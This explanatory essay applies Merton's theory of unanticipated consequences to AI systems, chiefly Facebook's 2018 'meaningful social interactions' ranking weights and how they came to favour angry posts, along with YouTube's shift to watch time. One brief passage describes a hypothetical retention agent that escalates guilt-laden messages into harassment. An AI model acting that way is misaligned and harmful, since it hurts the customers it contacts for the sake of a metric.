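# Unintended consequences of well-intentioned design in deployed AI

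## What did Merton mean by the unanticipated consequences of purposive action?

An unintended consequence is a result that the person acting did not aim for. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues described a well-known case in 2019, which also appears in *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026). A machine-learning model selected high-risk patients for extra medical care, and its designers used patients' health-care costs to measure how ill they were. Because the American health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the model missed many Black patients who needed the extra care.

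That model predicted costs, which was the task its designers had set, so it had not malfunctioned. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same distinction between accident and malfunction: a system can carry out its task effectively and still produce results its designers wanted to avoid.

Social scientists usually trace the general study of unintended consequences to the American sociologist Robert K. Merton's 1936 paper, *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*. Machiavelli, Vico, Adam Smith, Marx and Weber had all written about actions that don't turn out as planned. They used so many names for the problem, from providence to fate, that in Merton's view people had lost sight of its continuity and nobody had treated it systematically. He promised a monograph but later abandoned it. Tenner (2025), in *A World of Unintended Consequences*, suspects that it risked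 becoming a book about everything.

### Purposive action and its results

Merton was writing about conduct, which he defined as action that has a motive and therefore involves a choice between alternatives. The actor does not need a clear purpose, since Merton thought people's aims are usually hazy, especially when they act from habit. The actor also does not need to be rational in the sense of choosing the best available means. An engineer who changes a ranking formula on a hunch, vaguely hoping that users will like the product better, acts purposively in this sense.

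In Merton's strict sense, the consequences of an action are only those features of the later situation that would have been absent without it. In practice, they result from both the action and its circumstances, so the same action can have different consequences in another setting. They may affect the actor or other people.

Merton also distinguished what individuals do separately from what they do through an organisation with a common purpose. He thought organised action was the better object of study, because forming an organisation ordinarily requires its members to state a purpose and a procedure, which the sociologist can then compare with the outcome. Software companies are well suited to this kind of study. A company that changes a feed for hundreds of millions of people will often announce the change and give a reason for it, and its staff will have written down a target and measured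 whether they hit it.

Merton warned readers not to treat "unforeseen" as another word for "undesirable", but later usage has largely ignored the warning. The results an actor intends are always desirable to that actor compared with the alternatives, even if they are only the lesser of two evils. The results the actor fails to foresee may be welcome or unwelcome.

### Why foresight fails

The most obvious obstacle is ignorance. A human action usually has a range of possible results, some likelier than others, and which one occurs depends on circumstances the actor has not surveyed. Merton attributed some of these results to chance, meaning that their causes are too numerous and entangled for anyone to predict them. (Mica (2015), in *The “Merton Classification” in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected*, lists complexity as a separate source from ignorance.) Other facts can be found, but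 finding them takes time and energy that could be used for something else, so Merton treated the pursuit of knowledge as an economic problem of allocating scarce resources. He wrote that people who prize action over thought exaggerate this point but are partly right, since someone who waits until all uncertainty has gone will never act. In software, *The Role of Normware in Trustworthy and Explainable AI* (2018) distinguishes bugs, which are mistakes in building a system, from design faults, which occur when designers fail to consider a situation that later arises. It treats design faults as inescapable because the real environment is always richer than any model of it.

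Whether a designer is to blame depends on which kind of ignorance was involved. Nobody can blame a designer for missing a result that was impossible to predict. But if a week of testing would have revealed the result, the designer had decided how much effort to put into foresight, and an outsider can ask whether that decision was reasonable given how many people the product would reach.

Merton's next factor is error, which can enter at any stage. An actor may misread the present situation, draw the wrong inference about the future, choose the wrong course or execute the right one badly. He gave particular attention to habit. People assume that what worked before will work again, and because they are usually right, they stop checking. The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence in June 1996. According to BTW Media, the cause was a function that its guidance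 software had inherited from Ariane 4 and did not even need after lift-off. On Ariane 5, a 64-bit number in that function grew too large for the 16-bit format the code converted it to, and both guidance units shut down. *Ariane 501* (1996), a European Space Agency notice summarising the inquiry board's findings, reports that the programme's tests and reviews had led to thousands of corrections, but none of them had exercised this part of the system under realistic conditions.

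Another form of error is attending to only some of the factors that influence the outcome. Merton described a range from simple neglect to an obsessive refusal to consider certain parts of the problem. The health-care model falls near the mild end. Its designers attended to cost, which tracks illness but also tracks who receives treatment.

Merton described a different failing, the "imperious immediacy of interest," in which the actor wants the foreseen result so much that he does not consider what else the same act will do. Merton found this ironic because wanting something badly should lead a person to study carefully how to get it, yet strong desire can bias that analysis or prevent it. The unconsidered effects can be benign, as with Adam Smith's investor, who seeks only his own profit and increases the income of his society. They can also be harmful. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes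 a hypothetical company that instructs a software agent to reduce cancellations. The agent finds that guilt-laden messages work and escalates them until they amount to harassment.

Merton distinguished basic values from interest, although the two look alike from outside. A person moved by interest neglects further consequences because he is intent on a particular result, while a person moved by a basic value neglects them because he feels bound to act whatever follows. Merton's example is Max Weber's account of Protestant asceticism, in which believers worked hard and consumed little because their faith required it, and the wealth they built up as a result weakened their asceticism. Acting on a value can therefore undermine it. The same could happen on an online forum whose founders refuse on principle to remove any lawful post, if abuse from other users then silences its more vulnerable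 members.

The last factor applies only to predictions about people. Once a forecast is public, it becomes one of the circumstances that people act on, whereas predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit. Marx predicted that wealth would concentrate and the masses would grow poorer, but Merton argued that socialist preaching slowed this development by helping workers to organise and bargain collectively. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives software examples in which a prediction makes the predicted outcome more or less likely. A platform that predicts that a visitor will like a video displays it prominently, which makes a click more likely, while a traffic service that predicts an empty road sends drivers onto it and fills it.

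This factor now has a mathematical theory, part of which applies to the systems that choose what people see online. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded that accurate economic forecasting was impossible because forecasts influence the events they predict. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered him in 1954. Suppose a forecaster publishes a number ŷ between 0 and 1, and the outcome after everyone has reacted is y = R(ŷ), also between 0 and 1. If R is continuous, its graph must meet the diagonal y = ŷ somewhere, and a forecast at that point comes true after publication. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) extends this result by showing that learning algorithms can find such self-consistent predictions efficiently.

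Perdomo's second result is that predictions of this kind can match the outcomes and still be useless. Suppose users watch each video with exactly the probability that the platform predicts. A model that predicts one half for every video will look perfectly calibrated, since users do watch half of them, but it doesn't help tell which ones they will watch. A model that predicts 1 for every video will be right every time, because it has changed what people do. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call it learning when a model reduces error by fitting existing behaviour, and steering when it does so by moving behaviour towards something easier to predict. If a company checks its model only against data gathered after launch, the model may look accurate because it caused the behaviour it predicted. Merton did not have such systems in mind, but his point about public forecasts also applies to them, except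 that the forecast now reaches each user separately, as a choice of what to show.

In Merton's account, these factors can overlap, and no single one explains a concrete case by itself. For example, the Ariane 5 engineers relied out of habit on a component that had worked before. They had also left the new rocket's trajectory out of the guidance unit's specification, so the information that would have exposed the problem existed but did not reach the people who needed it.

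Merton was also impatient with the common remark after a failure that we would have foreseen it if we had only known enough. "Enough" here means enough to foresee the result, so the remark is a tautology that fits any surprise without explaining it. It also makes ignorance look like the only cause and more information the only remedy, when a designer driven by interest or principle may have the information and never look at it. A useful inquiry has to be narrower, examining what a particular actor could have learned at the time, what learning it would have required, and what stood in the way.

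### Two problems of method

Before explaining why an actor failed to foresee a result, one has to show that the action caused it. Merton called this the problem of causal imputation. He took his examples from current events, asking how far government measures had raised American production and how far Prohibition had caused the spread of organised crime. Both developments followed the policy in question, but both had other possible causes. Any claim that a change to a feed made a country angrier faces the same problem. The change may coincide with an election or an epidemic, and the people who use the product most may already differ from everyone else. Under Merton's strict definition of a consequence, proof requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the change.

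The other problem is to establish what the actor's purpose was, since people revise their stated purposes after the event. Merton gave the example of a rider who, when his horse threw him, said he was simply dismounting, and thought planners of national policy could do the same. The problem is smaller for organised action, because an organisation has usually recorded its goals, truthfully or not. Merton's test was whether the avowed purpose makes sense given what the actor did, what is generally known of the actor, and the situation at the time. If a company professes concern for its users' well-being but rewards its engineers solely for increasing the time users spend on its product, the stated purpose fits poorly with the reward, and the reward is better evidence of the company's purpose.

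The rider claimed that he had planned an accident. When a product has done harm, an actor may be tempted to do the opposite and describe a result he expected as a surprise.

### Unintended is not the same as unanticipated

That possibility is hard to state in the ordinary vocabulary, because most writers now use "unintended" and "unanticipated" as if they meant the same. Merton himself helped to blur them. The paper of 1936 concerns unanticipated consequences, but in his later and much more widely read *Social Theory and Social Structure* he used the two words interchangeably. In 2015 the social scientist Frank de Zwart pulled them apart again with a small table, which Singh and Kotasthane (2017), in *Differentiating Unintended Consequences from Unanticipated Ones*, reproduce and amend. With its cells filled in by description, it looks like this:

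| | Intended | Unintended |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipated | The actor expected the result and wanted it | The actor expected the result and did not want it |
| Unanticipated | Empty: nobody can intend a result without expecting it | The actor neither expected the result nor wanted it |

Merton's factors explain the lower right cell, but the upper right cell is neglected. A doctor who prescribes a drug does not want its side effects, but she knows about them and judges that the benefit outweighs them. De Zwart argued that in much of what passes for surprise in public policy, officials foresaw the harm and went ahead, sometimes because every alternative looked worse and sometimes because they did not much care. Ignorance and error cannot explain why these officials accepted a known risk. Calling both cells "unintended" hides that decision, which is one reason *Unintended by Design* treats the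 word as a means of dismissing ethical concerns. The economist Albert Hirschman doubted, for different reasons, that policies backfire as often as their critics claim.

Singh and Kotasthane accept the distinction but object that the table treats foresight as all or nothing. An actor may correctly foresee the kind of harm but badly underestimate the amount. Planners who mechanise an industry may expect some pollution, but a 75 per cent rise in emissions is different from a 0.5 per cent rise. Singh and Kotasthane therefore count the harm beyond what the actor expected as unanticipated. They also fill the empty cell with benefits larger than the actor planned for, and add benefits that nobody expected to the unintended side. Their first change matters most for software, where a company may test a feature on a small group, find a small harm, and then release the feature to a population in which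 the harm turns out differently.

Computer scientists have mostly adopted the broader term. *That's important, but* (2023), a study of how researchers in the field think about the effects of their inventions, deliberately uses "unintended consequences" for both foreseen and unforeseen effects, good or bad, including effects that the inventors did not address but could have foreseen. De Zwart's table has no separate cell for that last group. If a designer fails to foresee a harm because they didn't try, the harm is unanticipated, but the designer may still be to blame.

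### The systems, and what to ask about them

On large online platforms, Merton's analysis applies to two kinds of AI system in particular. One is the recommender system, software that chooses and orders the items each user sees, such as the posts in a feed or the next video in a queue. It usually measures success by engagement, which means recorded behaviour such as clicks, watch time, likes, comments and shares. Typically the system predicts how likely a user is to do each of these things with an item, combines the predictions into a score using weights the company has set, and puts the highest-scoring items at the top. The designers build their purpose into the system through these weights. Engagement is also a stand-in for something else, as cost was for illness, since a click doesn't show whether the person was glad of it afterwards.

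Content moderation is the work of removing, demoting or labelling posts that break a platform's rules. People do some of this work, but because of the volume, platforms leave much of the rest to classifiers, which are models that score how likely an item is to belong to a category such as hate speech. The platform picks a threshold, and software acts on items that score above it or sends them to a human reviewer. A classifier learns from examples that people have labelled, so it reproduces their judgments, including their oversights.

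For any harm that critics lay at the door of such a system, Merton's two problems and de Zwart's table together suggest four questions.

1. What was the stated aim? The best evidence is a statement from before the harm came to light, checked against what the designers measured and rewarded.
2. What care did the designers take? Merton's remarks on the cost of knowledge apply here. Nobody can test for everything, but some tests are cheap, and a change that will reach a billion people justifies more of them than a change that will reach a thousand.
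3. Did the design cause the harm? This calls for a comparison with a world in which the designers had chosen otherwise, or the nearest thing to it that an experiment can supply.
4. Did anyone foresee it? An organisation does not have one mind, and a junior researcher may have written down in March what the executives professed not to know in December. The question is therefore who foresaw what, how large a harm they expected, and whether the people with the power to change the design had heard about it.

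## How did Facebook's attempt to promote meaningful interaction come to reward anger?

In January 2018 Facebook announced that it would reorder its News Feed, the stream of posts people see when they open the site, to favour conversation between friends and family. By the spring of 2019 its own researchers had written memos about publishers and political parties that seemed to do better on the new feed by provoking people. Most of what outsiders know about the episode comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed in 2021. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) were the first to report it, in the *Wall Street Journal*'s *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead.*

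### From predictions to a score

The News Feed is a recommender system that uses engagement-based ranking, which puts the posts with the highest predicted engagement first. Lada, Wang and Yan (2021) give an inside account of the process in *How does News Feed predict what you want to see?* More than a thousand posts may be waiting when a user logs in. A light model cuts them to about 500, and heavier models then estimate how likely the user is to like each remaining post, comment on it, share it and so on. These estimates can favor different posts, since a user may be more likely to "like" a friend's running video but more likely to comment on an article about the Milky Way. The system therefore needs a rule for combining the estimates.

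Narayanan (2023), in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, pieced the rule together from Facebook's public descriptions and the leaked documents. Written out, the score of post *i* for user *u* is

score(u, i) = a(u, i) × [w₁p₁(u, i) + w₂p₂(u, i) + … + wₙpₙ(u, i)]

Each p is the predicted probability that the user will take a certain action on the post, such as liking it, and each w is the weight the company gives to that action. The factor *a* is affinity, or how close the user is to the person who posted. The software sorts the posts by score, then makes some adjustments, for example to avoid showing several videos in a row.

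Machine learning models estimate the probabilities from records of users' past actions, and Facebook employees set the weights by hand. The sum doesn't include a post's subject or tone, so a post about a christening and a post about a quarrel score differently only because users are likely to respond to them differently. Facebook ran other software, separate from the score, to demote posts classified as harmful.

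Narayanan reads the affinity factor as a deliberate attempt to favour friends and family, even where doing so reduced engagement somewhat in the short run. He points out that a system built purely to maximise engagement would not need the factor, because if users engaged more with friends than with brands, the models would learn that for each user from the data.

### Two reasons for the change

In December 2017, *Hard Questions* (Ginsberg and Burke, 2017) set out the research behind the new policy. Ginsberg was Facebook's director of research, and Burke was a research scientist there. *Facebook Admits Social Media Can Harm Your Mental Health* (Morris, 2017) summarised their post as saying that passive consumption of content can harm mood, while active interaction, especially with close friends, can improve well-being. In one experiment they cited, University of Michigan students who read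 Facebook for ten minutes ended the day in a worse mood than students who posted or talked to friends on it. Burke's work with Robert Kraut of Carnegie Mellon University found that people who exchanged more messages and comments reported less loneliness, and that the association was stronger for close friends.

The evidence supported only the conclusion that talking to people one knows does more good than scrolling. It did not cover arguing with acquaintances under a news story, which the software would also count as active interaction. The Center for the Digital Future's *Facebook needs a Surgeon General's warning* argued early on that emphasizing "meaningful" interactions would not make users happier.

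In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018), then head of News Feed, announced that the feed would favour posts likely to inspire "back-and-forth discussion in the comments" and would prioritise posts from friends and family over public content. His examples were a friend asking for advice, a friend looking for travel recommendations, and a news article or video that prompted a lot of discussion. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Facebook Is Making a Change Zuckerberg Says Will Decrease Engagement*, Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told users he expected time spent on the site and some measures of engagement to fall, but the remaining time to be more valuable.

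At the end of January, Zuckerberg reported that changes already made had cut time on Facebook by roughly 50 million hours a day, and Nieman Lab (2018) noted that the number of daily users in the United States and Canada had just fallen for the first time. But he also told investors that the company would not lose by the changes, because time spent interacting with people was more profitable than time spent passively consuming videos or news. WGBH (2018) presented this remark alongside his long passage on relationships and well-being. Fortune (2018) quotes him as saying that people who care about something are willing to see ads to experience it.

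The internal documents show that Facebook was also worried that users, whom it relied on for material, were contributing less, a motive its public statements left out. Metz (2021), in CNN Business's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, reports that in late 2017 users were commenting, liking and resharing less than before, and that charts of the decline preceded the decision. Hagey and Horwitz found the same worry in the documents they read. More interaction between people seemed to serve both the public motive and this one, so Facebook could not tell from a rise in interaction whether users were better off or only more active.

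### How Facebook set the points

The new measure was called meaningful social interactions, or MSI. According to an internal note of 21 December 2017, which Metz describes, staff had a little over a month to decide how much weight to give a comment relative to a like. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and to receive. Respondents cared more about who was interacting with them than about the type of interaction. Many put a low value on having their posts reshared, which they saw as something between the sharer and the sharer's friends.

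The staff also used experiments in which the software gave some posts slightly more likes and others slightly more comments, and estimated from the results how many more original posts people would write after each kind of feedback. This was a sensible way to find out what keeps people posting, but it did not measure well-being. Using these estimates meant that the scale for "meaningful" interaction partly reflected how well each action encouraged people to write new posts.

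For the first half of 2018 the scale was as follows:

| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction ("love", "angry" and others), or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Facebook counted a comment as significant if it had at least five different tokens (roughly, words). It then multiplied the total by a figure for how close the people involved were, which was 0.5 if they only belonged to the same group and 0.3 if they were strangers.

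Newspapers describe the role of these points somewhat differently. In Hagey and Horwitz's account, the points measured success. Facebook added up the interactions that had taken place, and its teams worked to raise the total. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in the *Washington Post*'s *Five points for anger, one for a "like"*, report similar weights in the ranking formula, which had counted an emoji reaction five times as much as a like since 2017. The two uses lead to much the same feed, because engineers who have to raise a points total will rank posts by the points they are likely to receive.

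Jenna Burrell, director of research at the non-profit Data & Society, told Metz that the surveys looked limited because the note mentions no questions about the content of posts or comments. Respondents could say that a comment from a close friend meant a lot to them, but nobody appears to have asked whether that was still true if the comment was an insult.

### What the points favoured

An example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose that, per 1,000 views, a family photo gets 80 likes, 10 "love" reactions and 2 long comments. A post that starts a quarrel gets 15 likes, 20 "angry" reactions and 12 long comments. Under the 2018 scale:

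- Photo: 80 × 1 + 10 × 5 + 2 × 30 = 190 points
- Quarrel: 15 × 1 + 20 × 5 + 12 × 30 = 475 points

The photo pleased 90 people and the quarrel perhaps 15, but the quarrel goes to the top of the feed. The ranking formula estimates in advance the expected points per view, found here by dividing each post's points by 1,000 views, which gives 0.19 for the photo and 0.475 for the quarrel.

The "angry" reaction contributes 100 of the quarrel's 475 points, and the comments contribute 360. If Facebook had set "angry" to zero and changed nothing else, the quarrel would still have outscored the photo 375 to 190. To rank the photo first, the company would also have had to cut the weight of a comment from 30 to below 11.5. If it had left "angry" at five, it would have had to cut the comment weight to below 1.5.

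Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* complained that the *Post*'s headline left readers believing that Facebook had singled out anger, when all the new emoji had the same weight and the harm was unintended. The Cato Institute added that "angry" was the least used of the new emoji and that users chose "love" 25 to 30 times as often, so "love" did far more to promote posts. A rare reaction is also a stronger sign of interest than a routine like, which is a reason to weight it more heavily.

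Both are right about the facts. Merrill and Oremus reported about 429 million "angry" clicks a week, against 11 billion for "love". But totals for the whole site don't determine which of two posts appears higher in one person's feed. That depends on how the reactions cluster, and Facebook's data scientists found in 2019 that posts drawing "angry" reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. The more serious weakness in the objection is that it addresses only the headline's claim about the emoji. Even if the emoji mattered little, the formula could still have rewarded anger, because it gave a long comment six times as many points as an emoji reaction, whatever the comment said.

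The closeness multiplier complicates matters, and it works in Facebook's favour. Take the photo's audience to be close friends, with a multiplier of 1 (an assumption, to keep the sums simple), and vary who is doing the quarrelling:

| Who is quarrelling | Photo | Quarrel, "angry" = 5 | Quarrel, "angry" = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close friends (× 1) | 190 | 475 | 375 |
| Members of the same group (× 0.5) | 190 | 237.5 | 187.5 |
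| Strangers (× 0.3) | 190 | 142.5 | 112.5 |

With these numbers, a fight between strangers scores lower than the photo. The designers' discount therefore worked best against arguments between strangers and did nothing about arguments between cousins. In the middle row, the emoji narrowly decides the result. A post on a large public page could also overcome the discount by drawing enough comments. At 0.3, 21 long comments per 1,000 views would have outscored the photo even with "angry" at zero.

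Averages also hide differences between users. The software predicts each person's behaviour separately, so posts earn almost no comment points when ranked for someone who never comments, and that person sees a calmer feed. People who have argued before are more likely to argue again, so the formula shows them more posts they are likely to argue about.

### What followed

By Facebook's own measures, the change mostly succeeded. The company told Metz that it had tested MSI three times before launch, at different strengths, on a subset of users. A November 2019 research note reviewing 2018 described MSI as "beneficial for most metrics". Daily users, revenue, and likes and comments between users all rose. Time spent looking at the News Feed also rose, although Zuckerberg had predicted it would fall. The change did not work everywhere. In April 2018 staff found that the metric was reducing the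 number of daily Android users in India, and by the end of September they had identified 11 countries where the feed mixed MSI with more recommended video.

The first signs of trouble to reach the press concerned publishers. Hagey and Horwitz report that Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, wrote to a Facebook official in 2018 about an article listing things that white people are guilty of saying. The article had drawn some 16,000 comments, many of them hostile, while his site's gentler material did poorly. In November 2018 a Facebook researcher found that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they had more negative comments, and that the same pattern held for 13 other popular publishers and domains. This was a correlation, and divisive subjects may attract both clicks and negative comments however a feed is ordered. The researcher argued in a memo that a publisher who noticed the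 pattern would earn more by provoking its readers, and that some would choose to.

Several European political parties told Facebook researchers that engagement with their positive and policy posts had collapsed after the 2018 change to the algorithm, and that they had adjusted in response. According to the researchers' note of 1 April 2019, one Polish party's social media team estimated that the new algorithm had caused its posts to go from half positive and half negative to 80 per cent negative. Spanish parties said they were trapped in negative campaigning.

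This is better evidence about the parties' reasons than about how much the algorithm changed. Nobody outside the Polish team appears to have counted its posts, and a party that runs a nasty campaign has an obvious reason to blame the software. Still, the parties were admitting to something discreditable, and the mechanism they described fits the worked example.

Reshares caused a separate problem. The ranking included a term that staff called "downstream MSI", which *What the Facebook Papers Taught Us About Affect and Design* (2022) also discusses. It estimated how much interaction a post would produce if the user reshared it, first among that user's friends and then among theirs. The system could therefore show someone a post less for its value to them than for the interaction it might produce after they reshared it. According to Hagey and Horwitz, Facebook's researchers found misinformation,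 toxicity and violent content unusually common among reshared posts. In 2020 Facebook replaced the term for political and health content, a change recorded in the documents that Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin published in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*. Hagey and Horwitz report that Zuckerberg resisted extending the fix to other subjects if it would substantially reduce MSI.

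The software that was supposed to hold down harmful posts was least effective on the posts the system promoted most. Merrill and Oremus report that an average post scored a few hundred points and that a demotion might cut a suspect post's score in half, which was usually enough to bury it. In 2019 a data scientist noticed that scores had no ceiling. A few posts reached a billion, and halving a score that high still left the post above everything else in the feed. (Scores that large can't come from the simple formula above, in which no probability exceeds one, so some other term must have been multiplying them.)

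Facebook changed the weights several times. The *Post* reports that it first cut the weight of "angry" in 2018, from five to four, but according to a December 2019 staff note quoted by Metz, all reactions still counted the same. One may refer to the ranking and the other to the metric. By 2020 a reaction was worth 1.5. A planning document from that July shows staff choosing between 0 and 0.5 for "angry" after asking the communications department which was "more externally defendable". In September they announced that it would count for nothing.

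After Facebook cut the anger emoji's weight to zero, Merrill and Oremus report, users saw less misinformation and less disturbing or violent material, and their activity on the site did not fall. The emoji had evidently made a difference at the margin, as it does in the middle row of the table. The extra weight on anger was therefore not increasing activity by then, so Facebook might have lost little by removing it earlier. Other fixes did reduce use. Narayanan describes a model that Facebook trained on user surveys to recognise posts that were "bad for the world". Its first version suppressed objectionable posts, but people opened the app less often, and the company deployed a weaker version.

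Narayanan also doubts that the 2020 revisions solved the larger problem. Facebook cut the weight of a reshare to 1.5 but kept the weight of a comment high, so comments counted for more than anything else. Posts that started arguments may therefore have done even better than before. Narayanan considers this likely but says nobody can be sure without further documents.

Facebook spokesman Andy Stone told the *Journal* that a change in ranking was not the source of the world's divisions, which had been growing for decades before platforms like Facebook existed. That is a fair reply to the charge that Facebook caused polarisation, but the memos' claim was narrower, that the ranking changed what publishers and political parties found worthwhile to post. A spokeswoman told Metz that MSI was not a "sea change", because likes, comments and shares had counted before, and that it was based on a significant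 amount of research. The documents also need careful reading. In Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*, a former member of Facebook's integrity staff warns that outsiders easily misread the company's internal posting culture. A memo may record what one employee thought that week, and colleagues sometimes disagreed in the comments.

Outside researchers have had to rely on publicly visible data. In *Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties*, Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah (2022) compared the Facebook pages of local Republican and Democratic parties in the United States. Near the end of 2018, comments, shares and reactions rose sharply on the Republican pages but not on the Democratic ones. They found no such jump on other platforms. In the first half of 2019, Republican posts received about twice as many shares in total as Democratic posts, although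 the Democrats posted more often. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate when the jump began, and the timing matched reports of changes to Facebook's algorithm.

The title's "may have" is appropriate because the break came months after the January announcement, Facebook altered its ranking repeatedly in between, and a midterm election fell in November. The result also does not show that the favoured posts were angrier. It does suggest that a ranking change made without any party in mind can shift a great deal of attention from one side to the other. Finding out whether such rankings also change what users think and feel requires experiments on users.

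Meta, formerly Facebook, still ranks the feed by prediction. Its *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, describes a relevance score for about 500 posts and lists many of the predictions used to calculate it, including how likely a user is to scroll past a post or click "show more". It doesn't give the weights, so nobody outside the company can repeat the calculations above for today's feed.

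### Why more engagement can mean less value

This is puzzling because Facebook wanted more than engagement. Its staff believed, with some research behind them, that comments were a sign of something good. Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which are what people's behaviour suggests they want, from stated preferences, which are what they say they want when asked. Engagement-based ranking relies on revealed preferences. The usual defence is that people know their own minds, so if they keep commenting, they must be getting something out of it.

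In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show how this inference fails. They borrow from psychology the idea that the mind has a quick, impulsive System 1 and a slower System 2 that considers whether an activity is worth the time. Someone with a bowl of crisps in front of them may keep eating, yet be grateful when the host takes the bowl away. In the model, a user looks at items one after another. If an item appeals to System 1, the user goes on to the next without reflecting. Otherwise, System 2 decides whether to stay.

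In a simplified version of the model, each item has a chance *p* of catching System 1. By System 2's standards, each item is worth one unit less than whatever else the user could be doing, so the user leaves at the first item that fails to catch System 1. The user therefore sees 1/(1 − *p*) items on average. At *p* = 0.5, the user sees two items and loses two units. If the designers raise *p* to 0.9, the user sees ten items and loses ten units, so engagement and harm both increase fivefold.

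The user would also have stayed for a long time if they had judged, using System 2, that the feed was worthwhile. A company that measures only the length of the visit can't tell the two cases apart, and an experiment that compares versions of the feed by engagement will pick the more compulsive one as readily as the more valuable one. More data of the same kind does not help, so the company needs other evidence, such as what users say afterwards or whether they return once the impulse has passed. Narayanan cites Facebook records showing that sending people more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year.

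MSI moved the company away from passive viewing, where System 1 has the most influence, towards comments, which take effort. It even screened out the laziest replies by requiring five different words. But people can put effort into a comment without reflecting on it. They type long comments when they are angry, and somebody who has just read an insulting reply may answer at once and regret it later. Each answer also gives the other person a reason to come back, so a quarrel that both people would rather have stopped can score higher than a conversation that both enjoyed and finished.

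Lada and colleagues say that Facebook asks users whether a post was worth their time and uses the answers to decide how much each predicted action should count. This helps set a suitable weight for the average comment, but it can't distinguish good comments from bad ones as long as both earn the same points. The documents that Cameron and colleagues published describe later attempts to distinguish them, including a note on filtering bullying and "engagement bait" out of the metric.

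The model treats the stock of posts as fixed, but on a real platform publishers watch their figures and adjust what they post. Mosseri's announcement had told them that pages whose posts people didn't comment on could expect the biggest losses. He also warned that goading people into commenting was not a meaningful interaction and that Facebook would continue to demote posts that did it. That rule caught crude appeals such as "comment YES if you agree", but not posts that provoked angry comments without asking for them. Narayanan quotes a former social media producer for Fox News, who said his team deliberately posted divisive material to draw comments. He also cites research on Twitter which found that American politicians became less civil because incivility won them attention.

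When parties adapt to the ranking, they add to its effect. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the feed gives a negative post twice the reach of a positive one. If half of a party's posts are negative, 67 per cent of what its audience sees will be negative. If the party then makes 80 per cent of its posts negative, as the Polish party said it did, that share rises to 89 per cent with no further change to the algorithm. Users comment on the posts they see, and the software learns from those comments to predict that they will respond to negative posts.

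Facebook's tests before the launch could hardly have detected how publishers would adjust to the new ranking. The tests applied it to a subset of users, and publishers don't change their output for a small part of their audience that they can't identify. They adjusted only after the change had reached everybody, when no unaffected publishers remained for comparison.

### Merton's factors in the MSI case

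Ignorance, one of Merton's factors, explains only part of the case. In early 2018 nobody could have known how a particular Polish party would respond. The multiplier for closeness was designed around friendship, so it meant less in countries such as Myanmar, where people used Facebook more as a news service, as Ethan Zuckerman of the University of Massachusetts told Metz. It was easier to guess that publishers would respond somehow. Narayanan recalls that YouTube ranked videos by clicks until 2012, when it changed its measure because the ranking had led to clickbait.

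The closest match is the error of considering only some of the factors that influence a result. The designers considered who was interacting and how, but not what they were saying. That omission resembles the health-care model's use of cost as a measure of illness, but Facebook's measure then became a target for people outside the company, who could learn to score well on it.

Immediacy of interest is also a plausible cause. Engagement was falling, and staff had little more than a month to weigh every kind of interaction for two billion people. Zuckerman thought a change of this size called for "thousands of different ways of testing it". Some employees had warned about the reaction weights. The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight* quotes one who feared a "higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content", so at least part of the problem was foreseeable.

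Narayanan attributes the engineers' lack of control to something close to what Merton called basic values. In Narayanan's reading, the engineers believed that the system should be neutral between kinds of content, except for posts that broke or nearly broke the rules, and that data should determine what people saw. Neutrality is a respectable principle for a company that all political sides accuse of bias, but it meant that nobody had to say what sort of conversation the feed should encourage. Because the formula counted all long comments equally, it favored the people who were best at starting arguments.

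## Did ranking by engagement cause the harms blamed on it?

The Facebook memos describe how publishers and political parties reacted to a new ranking. It is harder to establish whether such a ranking also changes readers. People with extreme opinions look for extreme posts, and software that predicts their clicks supplies those posts. A researcher who finds extreme posts in someone's feed can't tell from that alone whether the feed shaped the person's opinions or only reflects them, which is Merton's problem of causal imputation. Researchers have tried several ways to find out what the same people would have seen and come to think under a different ranking. Many of these studies examined YouTube, where the accusation was most serious.

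### YouTube's change from clicks to watch time

YouTube's ranking by clicks rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. YouTube later gave the example of someone looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match, who clicks on one promising video after another and finds a fan in a bedroom talking about the match. In March 2012 the company changed its suggested videos to favour those that kept people watching, and in October it did the same for search. YouTube said that people clicked less and watched more in its trials of the search change.

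The new system estimated how much a video would add to the viewing session, including whatever the person watched next, rather than simply preferring long videos. Views immediately fell by 20 per cent, and the company accepted the loss.

In *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, YouTube explained that if people were watching more, they were probably happier with what they had found. It also compared its audience with television's, concluded that it had a lot of growing to do, and mentioned more revenue for video makers. As with Facebook's MSI, the public-spirited and commercial aims were aligned. But in Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's model, people can watch longer without being happier. YouTube came to accept part of this. The engineer who wrote its later account admitted to staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language, and the company began asking viewers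 to rate what they had watched.

Meanwhile, people were watching more than a billion hours of YouTube a day, ten times as much as in 2012, and recommendations accounted for over 70 per cent of viewing time. These are YouTube's own figures, cited in the Benton Institute's *How YouTube Drives People to the Internet’s Darkest Corners*, a summary of a press investigation.

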